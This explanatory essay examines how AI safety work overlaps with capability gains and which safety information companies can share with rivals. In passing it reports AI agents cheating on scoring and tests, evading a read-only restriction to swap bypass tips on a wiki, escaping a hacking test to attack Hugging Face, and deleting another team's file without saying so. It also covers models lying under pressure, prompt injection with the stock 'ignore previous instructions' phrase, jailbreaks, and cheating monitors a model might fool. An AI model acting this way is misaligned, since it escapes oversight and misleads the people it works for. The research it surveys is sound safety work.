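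Nobody can observe what would have happened if ChatGPT had come out later, so the estimates in dollars and weeks are guesses. Later events seem to support Christiano's view that RLHF was coming anyway and Habryka's view that it was worth a lot to companies. They don't settle whether the early work did more good than harm.

### The cost of avoiding useful work

Christiano thought that avoiding all work that might make AI more useful would cripple alignment research. Safety researchers would have little experience of turning ideas into working systems, and would run into predictable and possibly huge problems when they finally had to. They would also find it harder to persuade other scientists to take speculative failures seriously, because they would never have fixed ordinary ones.

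Hendrycks and Mazeika considered a similar objection, that researchers need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. They replied that researchers already had plenty of neglected safety problems to work on, and could wait for the rest of the field to build stronger models. This is a good answer for a researcher who only needs a better model to study, but it is less convincing for RLHF, because the method that made models more useful was also the one safety researchers wanted to test and improve.

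The stricter standard also conflicts with another of Hendrycks and Mazeika's recommendations. They want researchers to lower the alignment tax so that future developers are more willing to include safety features. Developers will be most willing to include a feature that improves the product, but such a feature fails the stricter standard.

Christiano didn't want to count all work on RLHF as safety work either. He asked researchers to explain which important failure a project would help to fix. He was most interested in failures too rare to show up in training, tasks where people can't easily judge the answer, and cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers to users. A project to make a chatbot's answers more pleasant would presumably not qualify, even if it used RLHF. His approach doesn't require putting safety and capability on a common scale, but it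 relies on researchers' own arguments for their projects, and he accepted that people tend to underestimate the risks of their own work.

### When the same AI agents do both kinds of research

Human researchers can at least choose which projects to take on, but AI companies now also use AI agents for research. According to Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the main reason to use them for safety work is that there may be a huge amount of difficult work to do in very little time, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

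Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten failures to fix, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

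The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

They then took the geometric mean, which rewards progress on every benchmark. If a method closed 90% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 10% on the other, it would score √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, compared with 50% for an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one of them would score zero.

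Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers tackled. The comparison favored the agents, because they could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the human researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results.

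On power seeking, 95% of the agents' methods trained the model on which answers to prefer, mostly with a technique derived from RLHF. Christiano had expected later safety work to reuse RLHF's ingredients, and these methods did, although they addressed failures that were already easy to measure.

This was clearly safety research by its goals. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, but they had no rule against methods that raised those scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika's second step is also meant to catch safety work that adds capability.

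An earlier Anthropic experiment was harder to classify. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score measured how close the strong model came to one trained on correct answers, with 1 meaning a full match. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents reached 0.97 after a total of 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. This safety score also measured performance, so a company with only unreliable labels for its training data could want the same method for purely commercial reasons.

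The system that runs the agents is even less specific to safety than the methods they find. Chen and colleagues' experiment was safety research because of its instructions and benchmarks. Replacing the deception benchmarks with programming tests would presumably let similar agents work on making a model better at programming. Anthropic has published the system's code so that others can use it to align their own models. One can still class a particular method by what it does to a model, but an improvement in the agents speeds up both safety and capability research.

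AI agents that do research probably won't speed up alignment and capability equally. Chen and colleagues' agents could try many ideas because each took only half an hour to train. Some alignment failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, so testing a fix for them would take much longer. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

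Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends 20% of its research time on safety and the rest on capabilities. Research agents then make its capability research ten times as productive but its safety research only four times. Its safety output would fall from 25% of its capability output to 10%, even though both had grown. To get back to 25%, it would have to spend about 38% of its research time on safety. Releasing better research agents could therefore worsen the balance even if every safety project that used them passed Hendrycks and Mazeika's test.

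Agents also make the safety side of the test harder to trust. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. It reports that agents with a score to raise often misunderstood the spirit of a safety task, and that researchers who read the logs often got the wrong impression.

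*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Agents that share the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, so ten studies with the same result may provide little more evidence than one. The problem is worst for questions where people can't easily check the answer. Capability research is often easier to check, for example by seeing whether a program runs. A company that compared its safety progress with its capability progress could therefore overestimate the share that was safety.

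## Can the overlap between safety and capability be measured?

Hendrycks and Mazeika's test relies on a safety score measuring something different from a capability score. That is a problem if a more intelligent model does better on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) even when nobody has worked on its safety. A company could then train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks co-wrote, is named after this practice and tries to measure how many benchmarks allow it.

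### How the Safetywashing study worked

Ren and colleagues tested 26 open chat models and, separately, 27 base models. They followed three steps:

1. They scored every model on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the results on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives a standardised score, z.
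2. They combined the 12 scores into one. A technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum that varies most from model to model, which gives more weight to benchmarks that agree with the others:

   capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Spearman's correlation runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). With n models and no ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

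   ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)).

Here is an invented example with five models, two capability tests and three safety tests. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Fairness | Lack of weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −2 | 30 | 62 | 75 |
| B | 35 | 50 | −1 | 42 | 74 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 66 | 62 |
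| D | 65 | 70 | 1 | 55 | 58 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 2 | 68 | 70 | 41 |
| **Correlation with capability** | | | | **0.9** | **0** | **−0.9** |

The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A more capable model would probably score better on truthfulness too. Fairness is unrelated to capability here, and the more capable models know more about weapons.

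The two capability tests in the example agree perfectly, so a single number captures all the differences between the models. In the real study, a single number captured 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models. It also tracked the computing power used for training, with a correlation of 0.97 for base models.

### What rose with capability and what got worse

To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues pointed to the mathematics parts of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, whose scores correlate at about 0.82. Their own capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. They called anything below 0.4 low. These are some of the results for chat models:

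| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated text designed to unlock harmful answers | −0.28 |
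| MACHIAVELLI | Doesn't seek power in text adventure games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. MT-Bench is the most relevant to RLHF because it measures what RLHF trains for, and on this evidence it is nearly another capability test.

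The numbers in the middle of the table are less certain than they look. If capability and safety were unrelated, a sample of 26 models would still produce correlations between about −0.39 and 0.39 by chance 95% of the time. The models also weren't independent, because eight came from one family, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5.

The measured overlap can also depend on the formula for the score, as it does for calibration. Suppose one model gets 90% of questions right and always claims 90% confidence, while another gets 60% right and always claims 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their confidence matches their accuracy. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds accuracy × (1 − accuracy) to the calibration error, so the first model gets 0.09 and the second gets 0.24. Across chat models, better Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while better scores on a measure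 of calibration error alone correlated with it at only 0.20.

### Which problems should safety researchers work on?

Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that bigger models won't solve. If a property improves with more computing power, developers will improve it anyway. Ren and colleagues also wanted anyone proposing a new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, and developers to stop citing highly correlated benchmarks as evidence of safety.

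adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary on the LessWrong forum, gave a further reason. If AI systems start to automate AI research, safety researchers may have only a small budget of computing power, and they shouldn't spend it on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

The conclusion holds only if today's correlations last, and they may not. Among early language models, bigger ones did worse on TruthfulQA because they had learned more human misconceptions, but the trend later reversed. A researcher who applied the rule to those early models would have chosen to work on truthfulness because scale was making it worse. The forum summary mentions this reversal and includes a prediction that sycophancy would follow the same path.

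### What the correlations can't show

A correlation across models depends on which models companies have built. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that more capable models may also have had more safety training, because they came out later. If companies began removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, WMDP's correlation could turn positive without any change to the benchmark. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the paper's authors, who posts as adamk, agreed that the correlations don't show causation, but defended them as a starting point for predicting which problems will persist. He thought they made most sense among models trained in similar ways.

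A company deciding whether to share a method cannot judge from these correlations alone whether the method would make a rival's model more capable. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" instead of repeating a myth might raise its score on a truthfulness test. Truthfulness correlates strongly with capability, but the method may not improve a rival's model at mathematics or programming. Conversely, a method for resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) could make a model better at following instructions, even though resistance to jailbreaks correlates weakly with capability.

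Another commenter, nostalgebraist, questioned the emphasis on correlation rather than slope, meaning how much the safety score changes as capability rises. Two benchmarks that rank models in order of capability both have a correlation of 1, even if scores range from 50 to 52 on one and from 30 to 80 on the other. A safety method that added 5 points would stand out on the first benchmark, but on the second a company could get the same 5 points from a slightly bigger model. adamk largely accepted this and said the paper had used correlations as a standard measure. Slope seems the better guide to whether a company could pass off a bigger model as a safer one, although a small slope can also mean that the benchmark doesn't distinguish well between models.

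A property that improves with scale can still matter for safety. People use today's models, and a better one next year doesn't undo harm from a false answer now. The improvement may also fall short of what is needed, since a model that is right 99% of the time might still be too unreliable to run a power station. Ren and colleagues reasonably argue for prioritizing other problems, because researchers' time is limited and others will work on these for commercial reasons. But some of the benchmarks they use as examples don't measure progress in the research they were made for. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was created for experiments on whether people can get reliable answers from an AI that knows more than they do. A model's own GPQA score, which correlated with capability at 0.78, doesn't measure whether people can do this.

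There is also a tension in the advice, because the forum summary says the ideal is to find training techniques that improve as many safety properties as possible along with capability. If researchers found such a technique and every company adopted it, the relevant benchmark would start to look like a capability test. A high correlation may therefore mean either that a problem never needed safety research or that safety research solved it.

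### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

The models in the Safetywashing study date from 2024 or earlier. Later studies mostly support the broad pattern but show that individual correlations can change a lot with the choice of models and scoring method.

In the closest later check, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that were too easy or had formatting problems. Ethics scores again rose with capability, while more capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

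They also found that BBQ, a widely used bias test, seems to measure reasoning. A typical question asks who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy scores on BBQ matched their scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for recent commercial releases.

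Desai and colleagues found that they could predict how closely two benchmarks agreed better from whether an AI model had marked the answers than from whether the benchmarks tested the same thing. A safety test marked by an AI could therefore look unrelated to a multiple-choice capability test partly because of its format. Safety benchmarks with the same label also often disagreed with each other, so a low correlation with capability doesn't mean that a benchmark measures safety. *Safetywashing* had already made that last point.

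Honesty is the safety property most clearly separated from capability. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressured models to say something false, for example by asking for a misleading press statement, then asked neutral questions to find out what the models treated as true. They counted a lie when the two answers conflicted. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Several of the Safetywashing researchers also worked on this study, so it isn't an independent replication.

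For AI agents, the measured overlap depends heavily on which models are tested and how they are scored. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024–25. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The correlation between models' general knowledge and the share of harmless records they correctly recognised was 0.85 across the first nine models, but 0.16 across 20. When the researchers instead averaged accuracy on harmless and unsafe records, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.71. A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on R-Judge's headline score.

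Wang and colleagues also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. In the initial sample, more capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.44, but the correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the sample to 40 models. Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety by developer, which suggests that developers' choices matter, though the researchers couldn't establish the cause.

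Other recent measurements of behaviour and safeguards also found weak links with capability:

- *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity. Safety correlated at only about 0.10 with LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes.
- AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The strength of a model's safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much work its developer had put into them. On one system, experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many harmful biology requests. On another, released six months later, they needed over seven hours.
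- In July 2026, AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as capability rose. The institute said that cheating depended substantially on training techniques and "not just raw capability", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Models' dangerous knowledge and skills, by contrast, kept growing with their general ability. AISI reported that the best models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025.

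### What a direct test would need

To find out whether a safety technique raises capability, researchers have to train one copy of a model with the technique and another without it, then score both on safety and capability. The second copy should get an equal amount of ordinary training instead, because extra training of any kind can improve a model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 50 for honesty and 60 for mathematics. A copy trained with the technique scores 65 and 63, while a copy given the same amount of ordinary training scores 50 and 62. The technique therefore added 15 points to honesty and 1 to mathematics. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the mathematics gain at 3 points, 2 of which came from ordinary training. The researchers would need to repeat the training several times to see whether the 1-point difference is more than chance.

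The choice of capability tests matters too, because exam scores alone would not have shown most of RLHF's commercial value. A company worried about its rivals would also want to know whether users prefer the new model and whether it is cheaper to run.

Many published experiments do part of this. *The MASK Benchmark* compared two Llama 2 models with and without a method that adjusts their internal activity to make them more honest. The method raised honesty by 7 points in the smaller model and 13 in the larger, but the researchers reported no capability scores for the adjusted models. *SEDATE* (2026), which intervenes on a set of neurons to make models safer, has a more complete design. It compares seven models with and without the method on five tests unrelated to safety, including reading comprehension, summarising and school mathematics.

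The alignment-tax experiments described earlier come closest to a full test. Sun and colleagues' safety training and Goodfire's method for reducing made-up claims both made models safer without making them noticeably better at other tasks. But both methods improve properties that a company might expect to sell, so the results don't show that a company could share the methods without giving up a commercial advantage.

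Ren and colleagues considered asking everyone to hold the model constant in this way, but doubted the rule would last. Image recognition researchers had once proposed safety measures that controlled for capability, and later work gradually moved away from them. Ren and colleagues preferred benchmarks with the control built in, like the measure of calibration error. Such benchmarks would make it harder to mislead the public with a safety score, but a company still couldn't tell from the score what a method would do for a rival.

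The overlap may also depend on the size of the model, as it did in Bai and colleagues' work on RLHF. A company that tested a safety method only on a small model could therefore publish it believing that it would lose no competitive advantage, and still help a rival with a larger model.

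## Which kinds of AI safety information can be shared?

AI safety information includes training methods, incident reports, test results and rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The downside of sharing each kind depends on how much it helps a rival's product, what it reveals about the developer and whether it helps attackers. A company may not be able to tell how much a new training method would help a rival. Aviation's incident reports hardly ever help attackers. Reading that a crew forgot to set the flaps doesn't enable anyone to crash an airliner, but a detailed account of how someone got past a model's safeguards can enable others to do the same.

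### Sharing nuclear locks with the Soviet Union

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a case where the leader in a technology helped its rival out of self-interest. Both countries could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation. The early devices were also simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons.

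A lock on a nuclear weapon adds nothing to its explosive power, and the Soviets could use the lock's basic design without knowing how American warheads worked. AI safety methods often lack one of these two advantages. RLHF, for example, makes a model both safer and a better product. Another method might do little for performance but depend so heavily on a company's training system that a useful explanation of the method would also reveal how the system works.

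### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues asked which areas of technical AI safety rival states, mainly the United States and China, could work on together. Researchers from these two countries already collaborate more than those from any other pair, though their governments cooperate much less on AI. The paper identifies four risks:

- The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere. A safety technique may also improve performance, as RLHF does, or make a system more suitable for release.
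- It could help the rival more than the leader, either through the results or through knowledge and resources that the rival picks up along the way.
- It could expose other secrets. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks, for example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of those networks.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

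Bucknall and colleagues then considered how serious these risks would be in four areas.

**Verification** means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Checking a claim that both sides already know about is unlikely to teach anyone to build better AI. Some methods could, such as a mathematical analysis that uncovers properties the system's own developers hadn't noticed. The more practical worry is that an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips could also learn about its security. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, dealt with a similar problem by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. A rival that helped to build the checking tools might also build in a secret way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find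 flaws in them.

**Protocols** are written procedures and standards. They mostly record what everyone involved already knows, so sharing them reveals little technical knowledge. The main danger is political, because countries and companies have used standards bodies to favour their own industries.

**Infrastructure** includes shared software and computing clusters. A cluster that runs safety experiments can also train dangerous models, and a collaborator could tamper with it. But AI developers already have so much infrastructure that a little more might make little difference to capabilities. Some shared software, such as the British government's Inspect program for testing models, carries little risk of exposing secrets.

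**Evaluations** measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Measuring a model doesn't improve it, but testers also need elicitation techniques, or ways of getting a model to perform at its best. Telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. A test for a dangerous ability can also guide anyone trying to create it. Tests of hacking may require secret information, unlike tests for false or biased answers.

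Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they didn't advise against working on the harder two. They reasoned from examples and didn't measure how much any shared work had helped a rival. They also left the benefits for others to study, so a riskier area could still be more valuable.

### Which conclusions carry over to companies

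The risk of helping a rival catch up applies directly to companies that share safety information. The case for sharing protocols also applies well to companies, because a company can describe the steps it takes before a release without explaining how it trained the model. Companies would still disagree over standards, because each would prefer a standard that it already meets and its rivals don't.

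Companies would find it easier to share verification tools than to submit to the checks. An inspector from a competitor could see valuable secrets, as offshore oil companies feared. Even the amount of computing power used for a new model would interest rivals. A company could protect itself by agreeing to a check that confirms only that this amount is below some limit.

Infrastructure looks easier to share between companies than between states. The leading AI companies already have large computing clusters and their own research software, so a shared program for running safety tests would add little to what they can build. A company that put a backdoor in the program would also risk lawsuits and prosecution. A system that speeds up research, such as one that runs teams of AI research agents, would be harder to share because a rival could use it to advance capabilities.

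The warning about elicitation applies fully to companies, since a technique that gets more out of a model also improves the product. Other evaluations are easier to share, provided they don't contain information about weapons or hacking, which would be dangerous if an attacker obtained it, even if no rival company could profit from it.

### Incidents and near misses

In June 2026, AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. They were assigned to look things up on the internet and were supposed to be able to read pages but not write anything. They got around this restriction and used the wiki to exchange answers and tips for getting past other restrictions, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders.

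Other developers that read about this incident can check whether their own agents can write where they shouldn't. That makes their agents safer but not much better at finding information. The report mainly harms OpenAI's reputation, and perhaps adds to its legal risk, because it shows that the company's controls failed. OpenAI has said it is working on a framework for when and how to share such incidents.

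The more detail a company shares about an incident, the more it helps its rivals. Recordings of near misses gave a self-driving car company's rivals training data. Complete records of an agent's work could do the same for an AI company's rivals, and would also show how the agent approaches a problem. A short account of what happened, why, and how the company fixed it would prevent many repeat failures while helping rivals much less.

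Companies can't keep every incident secret. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is a public collection of 3,607 incidents that users described online. It includes 622 reports of destructive actions, and 121 incidents are classified as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model sorted them into categories. Users can usually see only what an agent did, so developers could add the most by explaining the cause. Bucknall and colleagues recommend first agreeing on what counts as an incident and who should hear about it, so that reports from different places are comparable.

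### Threat reports

A threat report describes how people are trying to misuse AI models or attack those who use them. One common attack is prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes such attacks. The company's co-founder, Zico Kolter, told TechCrunch that attackers could once simply tell a model to ignore its previous instructions. He said they now write long passages that gradually come to look like a legitimate part of the task, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

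Describing an attack without including the passages that make it work warns every developer without improving anyone's product, and it doesn't help attackers much. Publishing a successful attack in full would help people copy it until developers had fixed the weakness. Explaining how a company detects misuse could be worse, since attackers would learn what to avoid.

Developers who share this kind of information therefore have more to fear from attackers than from each other. They also all benefit from sharing it quickly, because a criminal banned by one company can try another company's model the same day. They can publish the general pattern and send the sensitive details privately to the people who need them, as cybersecurity teams often do.

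### Evaluation results

Rivals can't learn how to build a model from its test score, so the score gives them little direct help in improving their own products. But it can reveal how far ahead a developer is, which might prompt a rival to speed up, as in Ding's model of safety warnings.

For AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the British government's testers built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. They turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and both models in the title found a way in by themselves. Companies that run real networks need to know this, because they may have to strengthen their defences. Rivals can learn from the same result that such a model is possible, and criminals can learn which models are worth trying to steal or jailbreak, but the result doesn't show either group how to build, steal or jailbreak one.

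Publishing safeguard scores can also help attackers choose a target. InternetUA reports a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 prompt injection attacks would succeed against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, about 17% would work on Nemotron and fewer than 0.2% on Gemini. But even without the published score, an attacker could discover Nemotron's weakness after a handful of attempts, while most customers would never test for it. Publication probably helps customers more, since they can choose another model or add protection.

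Developers already publish many results of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on biological, chemical and hacking abilities and on how well the models can improve AI.

### Evaluation methods and tools

Shared tests for catching agents that cheat can be useful because developers can't find out about cheating just by asking the models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when British testers asked five leading models about the banned shortcuts they had taken, the models called those shortcuts wrong less than half the time.

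AISI used an AI monitor to check the full record of each model's reasoning and actions and mark any point where the model broke the rules. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used examples of cheating that people had identified to estimate how many cases it missed. NIST, the US standards agency, also used an automated tool to search test records and had people confirm the cheating it reported. Both warned that their tools could miss cases.

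A rival that copied such a monitor would learn more about its own models. It could also use the monitor in training, by not rewarding work flagged as cheating, and end up with a more reliable product. Even a measuring tool can therefore have some commercial value. As with Goodfire's probes, though, a model might learn to fool the monitor.

Another reason to protect test questions is that publishing the answers can make a test useless to everyone, including the developer that wrote it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of models' training data. An agent with internet access can also look up the answers. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, some models searched online for published solutions. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. A company can describe the kinds of situation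 it tests and how it scores them while keeping the tasks private.

### Safety frameworks and verification tools

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing dangerous abilities and deciding what to do when it finds them. It might require stronger safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A rival can't use this rule to build a more capable model. The main drawback for the company of sharing its framework is that outsiders can check whether it follows the plan.

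Security plans need more care because they could help a thief copy a model's weights (its parameters), and anyone with the weights has the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree on standards for protecting weights while each keeps its actual defences secret. Countries have long done this in cryptography, agreeing on public standards but building their own secure systems.

Tools for verifying claims can also be published. Knowing how a sound tool works shouldn't help anyone cheat it, and publishing it lets outside experts look for mistakes. A company only has to protect the private information that the tool examines.

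### Interpretability findings and training methods

An interpretability finding about one model or dataset, such as the faults that Goodfire found in Dolci, usually helps a rival less than a general method does.

Some safety findings could also help attackers. If researchers show how to make a model more likely to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its internal activity, an attacker could reverse the adjustment to make refusals less likely. This requires access to the model's weights, so the danger is greatest for models that anyone can download.

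Sharing training methods gives up more competitive advantage than sharing other safety information, because a rival can apply a good method directly to its own product. This doesn't apply to methods that rivals already have, such as basic RLHF. Knowing a training method seldom helps attackers, although they could use a detailed list of the dangers covered in training to find ones the developer had overlooked.

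### Comparing the categories

The table below combines the evidence above. Its ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured these downsides on a common scale.

| Information | Help to a rival's product | What it reveals about the developer | Help to attackers | Easiest part to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses | Low for a summary, high for full records that a rival could train on | Failed controls and possible liability | Low, unless it explains a weakness that still works | What happened, why, and the fix |
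| Threat reports | Low, because they are about attackers' methods | How it detects misuse | High if they include working attacks or detection methods | The general pattern of attack |
| Evaluation results | Low, because a score isn't a method | How advanced and how safe its models are | Some, because they show which models to target | Scores and how testers measured them |
| Evaluation methods and tools | Low for most, higher for elicitation and for tools that can guide training | What it looks for and may overlook | Low for most, high for tests that contain weapons knowledge | The design, without the test items |
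| Safety frameworks and protocols | Very low, because they mostly record known practice | Promises that outsiders can check | Low, unless they describe actual defences | Nearly everything |
| Ways to verify claims | Very low for the tools | Potentially a lot, if inspectors see too much | Low if the tools are sound | The tools |
| Interpretability findings | Low for one model's faults, medium to high for general methods | Faults in its models and data | Some, mainly for models anyone can download | Findings about a particular model |
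| Training methods | High if new and effective, low once rivals have them | Its priorities and parts of its training system | Usually low | Established methods and general principles |

Every category includes information that a company could share with little harm to itself, and most include information that it would want to protect. The level of detail often matters as much as the category. Sharing a summary of an incident does a company less harm than sharing the complete record, and a company can publish a test's design without its questions.

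### A method that stops agents cheating

Suppose a company discovers how to train AI agents that almost never cheat on their tasks. Cheating is a safety problem because it can cause harm outside the task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

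Cheating also makes an agent a worse product. Gray Swan's tracker puts agents through 25 scenarios and measures how often they cheat. In one of these, an agent had to free up space in a store of files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
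|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is much too large for chance to explain.

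A low cheating rate matters more to a customer when an agent does a long series of tasks without supervision. If each task carried the same independent risk, an agent with a rate of 0.8% would have a 92% chance of completing ten tasks without cheating, compared with 43% for an agent with a rate of 8.0%. Ordinary work may offer fewer incentives to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, but a business that has to check everything its agents do loses much of the benefit of using them.

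Kolter hopes that results like these will start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. He has an interest in this because Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for its public ones itself. The tracker was only a few days old in early December 2026, so it is too soon to know whether it will lead customers to switch. Still, a company with a rate below 1% can now advertise that advantage and has a reason not to help a rival match it.

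The company could share some of what it knows and keep the rest.

Information about the failure could explain when agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that they copy each other. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 34% still cheated after seeing that an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's work. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where the rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among agents that had seen no earlier work.

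A developer that reads about this finding can try removing rejected cheats from the records its agents share, and doesn't need anybody's training recipe to do so. The finding has some commercial value because it could make a rival's teams of agents more reliable, but the rival could discover the same thing by running similar experiments. A public collection of cheats needs a little care, because agents that search the web might find and copy them. Vaid tested only agents that saw their teammates' work, so nobody knows how large this risk is.

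The company could describe the test's scenarios, how it defines cheating, and the monitor it uses to detect cheating. It would keep the individual tasks private or give them to an independent tester.

Publishing the measured rate lets customers and regulators compare models. It also advertises the company that does best, as Waymo's crash figures do for Waymo, but a company with a rate above 50% would rather not publish it.

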